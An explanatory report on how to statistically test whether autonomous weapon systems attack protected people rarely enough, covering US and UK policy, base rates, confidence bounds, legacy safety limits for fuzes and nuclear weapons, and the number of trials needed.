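# Statistical testing standards for deciding whether an autonomous system is safe enough to carry weapons

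## What is being tested and what counts as an error

An autonomous weapon system can pick out and attack targets by itself once it is switched on. For decades, most navies have carried such weapons in the form of guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. Newer ones include drones that search for vehicles or people. Before a military arms such a system, somebody has to judge how often it will attack a civilian, a soldier who has surrendered, or a member of its own side. In statistical testing, testers estimate this by running the system many times, counting its errors, and working out how high the true error rate could still be, given the results. American policy requires rigorous testing but sets no error rate that a weapon must meet, which leaves open both what to count as an error and what to divide the count by.

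### Three kinds of weapon

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The Israeli Harpy drone has done this since the early 1990s, searching for enemy radar transmitters and destroying them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article, counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US definition.

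A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles and then dives onto its target, worked this way. A person flew the drone and picked the target, and onboard guidance could follow that target through the dive even if the radio link failed.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without help, but their designers have given the operator a way to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard example is a ship's missile-defence gun with a sailor supervising it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older defensive systems of this sort have caused less alarm than newer weapons. The user is on site and can switch the system off, and has a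 fair idea of what will make it fire because the targets are simple, such as shells and missiles in the air.

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is operated. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security points out that, by this account, the military is using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. An error rate measured while a person approves every strike reflects the combined performance of the person and the drone, so it gives little indication of what the drone would do alone.

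There is also a dispute about what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition to the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, because that software increasingly makes the choice that matters. If so, a trial of the drone alone would measure how reliably it reaches its assigned target, but would miss any error the software made in merging the feeds or assigning the target. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the definitions above are those of 2023.

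### Who must not be attacked

International law protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are prisoners, have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or are too badly hurt or ill to defend themselves. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, adds that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not one of these people. "Protected person" is a convenient name for anyone the law forbids attacking, including military medics and chaplains. Friendly troops need a separate category because the enemy may lawfully shoot at them. The American directive covers them with a broader term, "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

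Some of these categories can be recognized by appearance. In a war between regular armies, a uniform or the outline of a tank settles most cases, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Classification is harder in civil wars, where a fighter and a farmer may wear the same clothes and carry the same kind of rifle, and only their conduct separates them. The article acknowledges that civilians can lose their legal protection by keeping watch, phoning in mortar strikes, carrying supplies to a fighting unit or planting bombs. A sensor may register little of this conduct, and may not show whether a man on a phone is directing mortar fire or making a personal call. Where there is doubt, the law requires that the person be treated as a civilian.

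Surrender depends on conduct too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag as the usual signals, then adds "or in any other suitable fashion". That phrase leaves the list open, which makes a test harder to write. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argued that surrender is far harder for a machine to recognise than a tank is. The signals vary between countries and between kinds of unit, so recognising one means recognising an intention. Some soldiers also fake surrender to gain an advantage, and a machine that could not tell fake surrender from real would be easy to fool.

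*Bombs, Bots* disputes this. It argues that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so nobody has to infer hidden intentions, and that machines can reliably recognise a person who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. Some existing platforms include this function. This is a fair answer for the standard gestures, and Sparrow's doubts about basic machine vision are much less convincing now. The worry about context remains stronger. A soldier with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, and a system's success with the standard gesture is weak evidence that it would recognise that soldier's surrender.

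The law protects a wounded person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, which depends on what the attacker could reasonably know. It requires less of a fast-jet pilot than of an infantryman clearing a trench, who can look and listen before firing. If the same standard were applied to machines, a weapon with worse sensors would commit fewer violations when it shot the same wounded men. A test should not reward worse sensors, so it is better to score each case by the person's actual condition, which testers know because they set up the trial, and leave the question of excuse to the lawyers.

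### Where an error can arise

An attack has four steps. The first is detection, in which the sensors register that something is there. A failure here can mean that the system doesn't account for a child behind a parked truck. Classification then assigns what was detected to a category, such as enemy soldier or civilian. The decision to engage applies the commander's limits on where, when and against what the system may fire. This decision can be wrong even after a correct classification, for instance if the system fires on an identification several seconds old and the soldier has since put up his hands. The last step is the weapon's effect, where a bullet or blast may hit somebody other than the target.

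The rate of wrongful engagements should decide whether a weapon is safe enough. A wrongful engagement is an attack on protected persons or friendly forces that the operator did not intend, whichever step in the chain was at fault. A stray round that hits a medic counts, and so does an attack on a medic whom the software mistook for a rifleman. The classifier's accuracy is easier to measure, but it covers only one of the four steps.

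This rate excludes a large category of harm, the killing of civilians near a correctly identified military target. The law allows an attack even when the commander expects such deaths, provided that the attacker takes feasible precautions and the expected loss is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The American directive's definition of "unintended engagement" does include collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Testers who follow the directive therefore need to record such damage too, preferably as a separate count.

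*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives an example of how much the two kinds of harm can differ. An enemy command centre in a city holds mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. In the example, up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the drone is lawful, and that a commander who has both weapons may not choose the bomb.

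The bomb kills more civilians than the drone, but it has zero wrongful engagements and the drone has three to five. So the rate measures how well a weapon tells people apart and captures only part of the harm it does. The legal conclusion is open to challenge because the drone, unlike the bomb, singles out those cleaners and secretaries. But even someone who accepts it needs the figure of three to five before the attack, and that figure has to come from testing.

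### False positives and misses

Suppose a classifier sorts everyone it observes into targets and non-targets. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a non-target that it flags as a target, and a miss is a real target that it fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of all real targets that it fails to flag.

What counts as a "false positive" or a "false negative" depends on what the software is looking for. Sparrow has a surrender detector in mind, so he uses "false negative" for a surrendering soldier whom the machine treats as still fighting. For a target classifier, the same error is a false positive. Anyone comparing two test reports has to check how the terms are used in each.

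Most classifiers produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a score counts as "target". Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer civilians but miss more enemies, and lowering it does the reverse. Better sensors or software can reduce both errors at once. A false positive rate is of little use without the miss rate at the same threshold, because a weapon that never fires has a false positive rate of zero. Such a weapon would not satisfy the Department of Defense's directive, which calls for unintended engagements at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

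### Why a 1% error rate can mean mostly wrong targets

Suppose a system observes 1,000 people in a town, 10 of whom are combatants. If it flags 90% of the combatants and 1% of everyone else, it flags 9 combatants and about 10 people who are not combatants.

| | Flagged as target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 10 | about 980 | 990 |
| Total | about 19 | about 981 | 1,000 |

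Over half of the people flagged, about 52% before rounding, are innocent. The arithmetic comes out this way because of the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone observed, which here is 1%. Non-targets outnumber targets 99 to 1, so a small fraction of them is still a crowd. If *f* is the false positive rate, *m* the miss rate and *b* the base rate, then:

share of flagged people who are not targets = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*]

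On a front line where 500 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the same system would flag 450 of them and 5 other people, so only about 1% of its flags would be wrong. In a city where one person in 1,000 is a combatant, about 92% would be wrong. To reduce wrong flags in the original town to a tenth of all flags, while still catching nine combatants in ten, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from one in 100 to about one in 1,000. Reducing them to a hundredth would require a rate of about one in 11,000.

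A cautious rule of engagement, such as holding fire until the person flagged uses a weapon, may keep many false flags from leading to attacks. Tests should also measure how many it stops.

### Errors per what?

A 1% error rate is meaningless unless the testers state the exposure, the unit in which they count opportunities for error. If a drone makes 100 two-hour flights, observes 100,000 people who are not targets, and carries out 500 attacks, a manufacturer could describe any of these results as a 1% error rate: 1,000 people wrongly flagged (one per hundred non-targets observed), 5 wrongful engagements (one per hundred attacks), 2 wrongful engagements (one per hundred flight hours), or 1 wrongful engagement (one per hundred flights).

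Even a rate "per person observed" can be ambiguous. A camera may classify the same pedestrian again in every frame of video, so an error rate per image is not an error rate per person. If each classification carried an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a pedestrian classified 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real figure would usually be lower.

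### How sure a test can make anyone

A test covers a sample of cases, and the share of errors in that sample is only an estimate of the true rate. A system that completes 20 trials without an error might still have a true error rate of several per cent. Testers therefore also report an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. A 95% level means that if many teams tested the same system in the same way and each calculated its own bound, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true rate. If the share of errors stays the same, running more trials lowers the bound towards the observed rate.

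A requirement such as "no more than one wrongful engagement in 1,000 attacks" is ambiguous unless it states whether the limit applies to the rate observed in testing or to the upper confidence bound on the true rate. Applying it to the upper bound is much stricter and guards against approving a bad system after a lucky test.

Where to set the limit is partly a moral question. Sparrow describes three possible standards for recognizing surrender: the reliability human soldiers achieve in the field, the reliability they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort to check, and near perfection, since a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked. He does not choose among them, but he notes that nobody can demonstrate perfect reliability, because a system that has never failed may still fail later.

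## What military rules require, and the numbers set for other hazards

Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical limit on how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong person, but the American military does set such limits for other hazards. A shell's fuze may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of arming or going off before anyone starts to fire it, and the limit for an accidental nuclear explosion in storage is one in a billion. Engineers can support those figures because they know how the parts of a fuze or a warhead fail. They know much less about the failures of software that has learned to recognise targets from examples.

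### What the American directive requires of tests

The Department of Defense requires developers to check that a weapon's hardware and software work as designed. It also requires realistic trials, ending with operational testing, in which military users try the complete system in conditions meant to resemble combat. Together, the checks and trials must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get the operator's input.

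The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. If an enemy fools a drone into attacking a bus, the drone has failed, so testers have no grounds to exclude such cases as unfair.

The directive uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" but specifies no confidence level, maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. One programme could declare sufficient confidence after 50 trials and another only after 5,000, and neither would contradict the text.

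The nearest thing to a scale is a rule that test plans must establish reliability to a "sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". It makes sense to vary the standard with the consequences. A weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea has few opportunities to kill a civilian, while an armed robot in a market has many, so a single error rate would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But the rule could set a figure for each level of danger, and the department's general safety standard already has a scheme of that kind.

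Numerical thresholds may exist that are not public. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the directive calls for testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice. One of those principles is reliability, which it describes as testing "within those defined uses", again without giving a number.

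Testing continues after the weapon is fielded. Developers must retest the software after changes to check that safety features still work, and the military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for new trials. They must also show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. Quick reprogramming helps when a weapon starts making a dangerous mistake, but each reprogramming produces software that differs from the version that was tested.

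### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons skip the review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

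Before development, officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, they confirm that testing has assessed the weapon's performance and reliability in realistic conditions. The directive sets no minimum test result, so the officials decide whether the results are good enough.

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A new version needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a manufacturer might treat a classifier retrained on pictures from another country as a routine update even though a statistician might consider it a new weapon.

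Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

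All of the exempt systems must still be tested. An autonomous weapon designed to fire at people fits none of the exemptions. A drone that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous operation is exempt only if its autonomous use falls within one of the defensive or non-lethal categories.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense noted that the 2012 version of the directive also allowed this, but under that version the waiver could not remove the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 waiver clause omits that limit, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. The clause doesn't lift the testing requirement, but a unit that needs a weapon within weeks will have little time to test it.

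Past decisions would help show what "sufficient" means, but few are public. Before the 2023 rewrite, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the rewrite, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

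### Proposed changes in Washington

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for the update to the directive and requires a review every year. Officials could use the annual reviews to add a numerical limit, but the memorandum does not require them to.

The memorandum separately ordered the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit, by 3 October, standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Two White House officials then review the methods before they are published "where appropriate", so some may remain secret. The Pentagon does its part through the National Security Agency, and the order singles out "high-security AI systems", so the methods may focus more on tampering and data theft than on wrongful engagements.

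Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) in June. The bill would write much of the directive into law, including the phrase about a "sufficient standard". It sorts weapons into those that pose "little to no risk" to life if they fail and those that pose "moderate to high risk", but gives no probabilities for either group. A working group would issue safety standards, which could presumably include numbers.

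Under the bill, each verification would last three years. The directive sets no expiry date, so the bill would force a new review of weapons that have changed gradually. But three years is a long time for software that developers may retrain every few weeks, and the bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified.

One exemption in the bill, for weapons that no human continuously monitors, comes close to a statistical standard. The secretary of defense could grant it after finding the weapon "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives that are continuously supervised. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

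To make that comparison properly, officials would need error rates for both weapons, measured in the same conditions. They would also need to decide how large a difference the tests must show, since a small one could be due to chance. The bill doesn't address either point. It also has no rule for when safety and reliability conflict, as they would if the unsupervised weapon attacked fewer civilians but missed more of its targets.

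The exemption would also remove weapons from the bill's testing duties, which apply only to systems covered by its general policy. An unsupervised weapon would have to pass a review to get the exemption, but the bill would then not require anyone to retest it after changes or monitor it in service. The directive might still require both. Even so, it seems odd to relax the statutory checks on a weapon that nobody is continuously watching.

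The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes several additions, including requirements that weapons record the data and logic behind their choice of targets and that the Pentagon keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would supply the errors for an error rate, but analysts would also need a record of the weapons' total use, including uneventful flights and attacks.

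The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected. That same year, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the Senate version had yet to reach the floor. Neither committee's text binds the Pentagon unless both chambers agree on it and it becomes law.

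### What lawyers need from the tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to review whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the treaty but carries out similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

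A weapon is unlawful everywhere if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target. The treaty gives no error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful. Reviewers could more easily do without one when they mostly dealt with shells and bombs, because they could check how far rounds landed from the aim point and leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself, so reviewers also have to know how well it selects targets.

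A lawyer reviewing a weapon needs its error rate in each setting, as well as the average. Suppose a weapon makes one wrongful engagement in 900 trials in open desert and 19 in 100 trials in a town. Its observed error rate is about 0.1% in the desert and 19% in the town, but the average over all 1,000 trials is 2%. A lawyer who saw only the average might approve the weapon for both settings, when the separate figures could lead them to approve it only for the desert.

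Reviewers therefore need results for each set of operating conditions, with the number of trials behind each result. They also need the false positive and miss rates at the threshold soldiers will use, and a description of what the weapon does when a classification is uncertain. If developers later change the threshold or retrain the classifier, the legal opinion will be based on figures that no longer describe the weapon.

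### British policy and the UN text

Britain's main rulebook on military AI, from office software to weapons, is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Like the American directive, it calls for testing throughout a system's life and more scrutiny where the risk is higher, and it sets no general limit on wrongful engagements. A comparison of the policies of Australia's allies, published on the Australian Army's professional education site, The Cove, finds that they describe the human role differently. A tester could not derive a pass mark from either the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", or the "context-appropriate human involvement" required by Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

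A United Nations group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. The Congressional Research Service (2025) compares this description with the American one.

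The word "combination" could include the targeting software that CSIS wants to count as part of the weapon, in which case testers would have to test the software and the drone together. But the description only defines which weapons the talks cover and sets no performance standard. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the group's wider draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

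### Hazards that do have numbers

For some other hazards, military and civil authorities have written down how rare a failure must be.

| Hazard | Highest acceptable probability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze arms or goes off before the arming sequence starts | 1 in 1 million | per fuze |
| Accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Accidental nuclear detonation in a fire, crash or similar event | 1 in 1 million | per accident |
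| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | about 1 in 1 billion | per flight hour, for each type of failure |

The fuze limit comes from MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuze safety, and applies from the factory until someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. The limits are looser after that. For example, once a shell has left the gun, its fuze may have up to a one-in-1,000 chance of arming before the shell is a safe distance away. A rule for autonomous weapons could likewise set different limits for transport, patrol and attack.

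The nuclear limits are named after Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who issued them in 1968. Under a related rule, if the conventional explosive inside a warhead goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, covers a much wider range of hazards. It rates risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability, which ranges from "frequent" to "improbable". An appendix gives example figures in which a "remote" accident has a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 over an item's life, and an "improbable" one is less likely than that. Any accident that could kill someone is in the highest severity class. The standard rates the risk of such an accident as serious if it is "remote" and as high if it is more likely than that.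 A more senior official must accept the risk when the rating is higher.

If each drone of a certain type had a one-in-2,000 chance of wrongly killing someone during its service life, that probability would count as "remote", but an army that bought 10,000 of them should expect about five such deaths. The scheme could be applied to autonomous weapons in this way, but the limit should take account of how many weapons an army plans to use.

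These figures mostly concern events that should never happen, such as a shell exploding in a warehouse. A wrongful engagement by an autonomous weapon is most likely when its users have deliberately sent it to attack. The American military has also set limits for weapons in use, including a 1% limit on submunitions that fail to explode. But nobody can simply apply the figure for fuzes to autonomous weapons, and the right limit for them is disputed.

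### How engineers support a one-in-a-million figure

The fuze standard relies on design rather than having manufacturers fire millions of fuzes to check the limit. It requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself and each released by a different physical force. In an artillery shell, one lock may open under the acceleration in the barrel and another under the shell's spin in flight. A fall from a truck doesn't produce the kind of acceleration or spin needed to open them.

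If two locks each fail once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. Engineers can check a one-in-1,000 failure rate with thousands of tests on each lock. They then combine the results in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and traces back every combination of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must all occur, and add them when any one failure is enough. Adding is a close approximation when the probabilities are small.

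The multiplication depends heavily on independence. Let *p* be the failure rate of each lock and *c* the share of one lock's failures that come from a cause which also defeats the other, such as corrosion. The chance that both fail is then roughly:

*p*² + *cp*

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *c* is only 1%, the result is about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the limit. This is why the standard requires different physical forces, and why safety engineers spend so much effort looking for shared causes.

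Nuclear weapon designers also rely on physics. In modern American warheads, switches called strong links block electrical power from the detonators until they receive specific signals. Other parts, called weak links, are essential for detonation and fail early in a fire. The warhead should therefore be unable to detonate before the heat can destroy the strong links. Engineers can test these parts by heating and crushing them in a laboratory, without setting off a nuclear explosion.

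Aviation regulators used accident records to set a limit for catastrophic system failures. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate among them, which limited each to one per billion hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that long, so manufacturers don't measure the rate in flight. They show that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, and calculate how often the necessary combination of faults would occur.

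Such calculations can be badly wrong. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The designers had considered it extremely unlikely that all three would fail together. More than 100 people died in the crash landing.

### Why the method works poorly for a learned classifier

These methods were already hard to apply to conventional software. A bolt may break because it has worn out, but a programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the software receives an input that triggers it. Aviation authorities therefore require stricter design, review and testing for more critical software, rather than asking manufacturers to prove that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

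MIL-STD-882E similarly treats the failure probability of a software function as very hard to determine, and instead bases the amount of analysis and testing on how much control the software has and how severe an accident could be. It requires the most for software that controls a lethal function when nobody can intervene. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to follow this standard, but they can complete the directive's software safety work without estimating how often the weapon will attack the wrong person.

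Fault trees are even harder to apply to a learned classifier than to ordinary software. A fault tree requires a list of the things that can go wrong, with a probability for each, and nobody can write a complete list for a classifier. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the rule that caused a mistake. A classifier learns its rules from training examples and stores them across millions or billions of numbers, few of which anyone can interpret. It can mistake a broom for a rifle even when every component is working as designed.

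The error rate also depends on the weapon's surroundings. Fuze engineers can specify a range of temperatures and vibrations and test at the extremes, but street scenes have no similar scale with the hardest cases at one end. A classifier might do well in snow and in crowds but fail on people carrying umbrellas in the rain, a case testers may not think to try.

A second classifier is a less effective check than a second lock. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of non-targets and their errors are independent, both will flag the same non-target once in 10,000 cases. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will do so once in 200 cases. Some repetition is likely, because developers often train classifiers on similar data and the same things are hard for all of them to classify. A heat sensor and an ordinary camera differ more than two cameras do, but a man carrying a long pipe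 may look armed on both.

Developing programs separately doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs decided whether a simple missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. Across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The size of the effect may differ for classifiers, since these programs were written by hand, but the experiment is a good reason to measure shared errors instead of assuming that they are rare.

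An enemy can make shared errors more common by searching for a disguise that fools both sensors. Two locks may also corrode at once, but that happens without anyone searching for a weakness they share.

Fault analysis still works for the simpler parts of an autonomous weapon. Engineers can build separate locks that stop the weapon from firing outside a set area, after a set time or without an arming signal, and can test and analyse these much as they would a fuze. The locks also reduce the number of people the classifier could misidentify. If protected people are present on one mission in 100, and the weapon wrongly attacks on 1% of those missions, the rate is one wrongful attack in 10,000 missions.

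The locks can confine the weapon to the area, but civilians can still enter it. If the area fills with refugees and protected people are present on every mission, the rate of wrongful attacks rises to one in 100 missions, even if every lock works perfectly. To bring the rate back down to one in 10,000, the developers would need trials showing that the weapon wrongly attacks on no more than 0.01% of missions with protected people present.

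## How many trials it takes to show a low error rate

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks on no more than 0.01% of missions, its developers would need about 30,000 test missions with no wrongful attacks. With one wrongful attack, they would need about 47,000 in total. Both figures come from a calculation that works for any rare event and assumes that the test missions are independent, have the same chance of error, and resemble real use. Actual tests often break these assumptions, usually in ways that raise the number of missions needed.

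### Tests with no failures

Let *p* be the chance that a weapon makes an error in one trial. The chance that it completes *n* trials without an error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an error, so 100 clean trials are poor evidence that a weapon's error rate is below 1%. A weapon with a 1% error rate has just under a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without an error.

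In a zero-failure test, a weapon passes only if it completes every trial without an error. To rule out an error rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that a weapon with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
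| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

If a test range could stage 20 realistic attacks a day, 2,995 trials would take about five months and 30,000 would take over four years.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. An upper confidence bound after *n* error-free trials is therefore about 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3%.

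The rule of three is recommended only for more than 30 cases, because it overstates the bound for smaller numbers. For 20 trials without a failure, it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 13.9%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots. For 50 such trials, the exact bound is 5.8%. Testers can also count exposure in hours or miles, an option that *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes in its review of driverless-car research. By the same rule, 3,000 flight hours without a wrongful engagement would rule out a rate above one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence.

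Many existing AI tests are too small to rule out fairly common errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight collections of prompts that researchers use to test chatbots for harmful answers. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to show an error rate below 1 in 100, but the largest had only 2,100, too few to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of answering 520 prompts without giving one.

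An upper confidence bound on a failure rate can be much higher than the chance that the next trial will fail, though the two are easy to confuse. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let software agents act without human approval, gives the example of ten runs without a failure. The upper bound is 25.9%, but for someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely, the chance that the eleventh run fails is one in 12, or about 8%.

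The same paper warns that a limit on the error rate per action is a poor guide to the risk over a long period of use. If a weapon makes one wrongful engagement per 1,000 attacks, a force that carries out 500 attacks has a 39% chance of at least one. For a 95% chance of none, the rate would have to be about 1 in 9,750, and the weapon's developers would need about 29,200 error-free trials to demonstrate that.

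### Tests with some failures

A weapon that fails once in testing may still meet its limit. The standard way to calculate the upper bound in this case is the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934. For a test with *k* failures in *n* trials, the bound is the error rate at which a weapon would have only a 5% chance of *k* or fewer failures. When *k* is zero, this is the same calculation as before.

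To rule out a failure rate of *p*, testers need about 4.7/*p* trials if there is one failure and 6.3/*p* if there are two. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that means 4,742 and 6,294 trials. Two failures in 6,294 trials is an observed rate of about 1 in 3,150, which is about a third of the limit. In longer tests, the observed rate can be closer to the limit. With 12 failures, testers need about 19,400 trials, which is an observed rate of about 1 in 1,620.

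### The risk of rejecting a good weapon

The 2,995-trial test rejects 95% of weapons with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but it also rejects many with much lower error rates. A single failure is enough for rejection, and a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon would need an error rate of about 1 in 58,000.

Engineers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Testers can lower the producer's risk without raising the consumer's by running more trials and allowing some failures:

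| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 5% | 82% | nearly 100% |

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends choosing the number of trials by setting limits on both risks. Its example is a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted one. As the table shows, a weapon with that failure rate needs about 19,400 trials to have a reasonable chance of passing, more than six times as many as the zero-failure test requires.

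A manufacturer can therefore improve its chances of passing either by paying for a longer test or by building a weapon with an error rate far below the limit and taking the short test. A rule that specifies only a confidence level leaves this choice to the manufacturer, which seems reasonable because the risk to civilians from a bad weapon is the same either way.

### Continuing after a failure

Suppose a weapon fails once in its 2,995 trials. Its developers may want to continue to 4,742 trials, where one failure would be acceptable, and then to 6,294 if it fails again. Each test alone has a 5% consumer's risk, but a weapon that can take all three has three chances to pass. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 9% chance of passing at some point. If the developers could extend the test for as long as they liked, that weapon would eventually pass.

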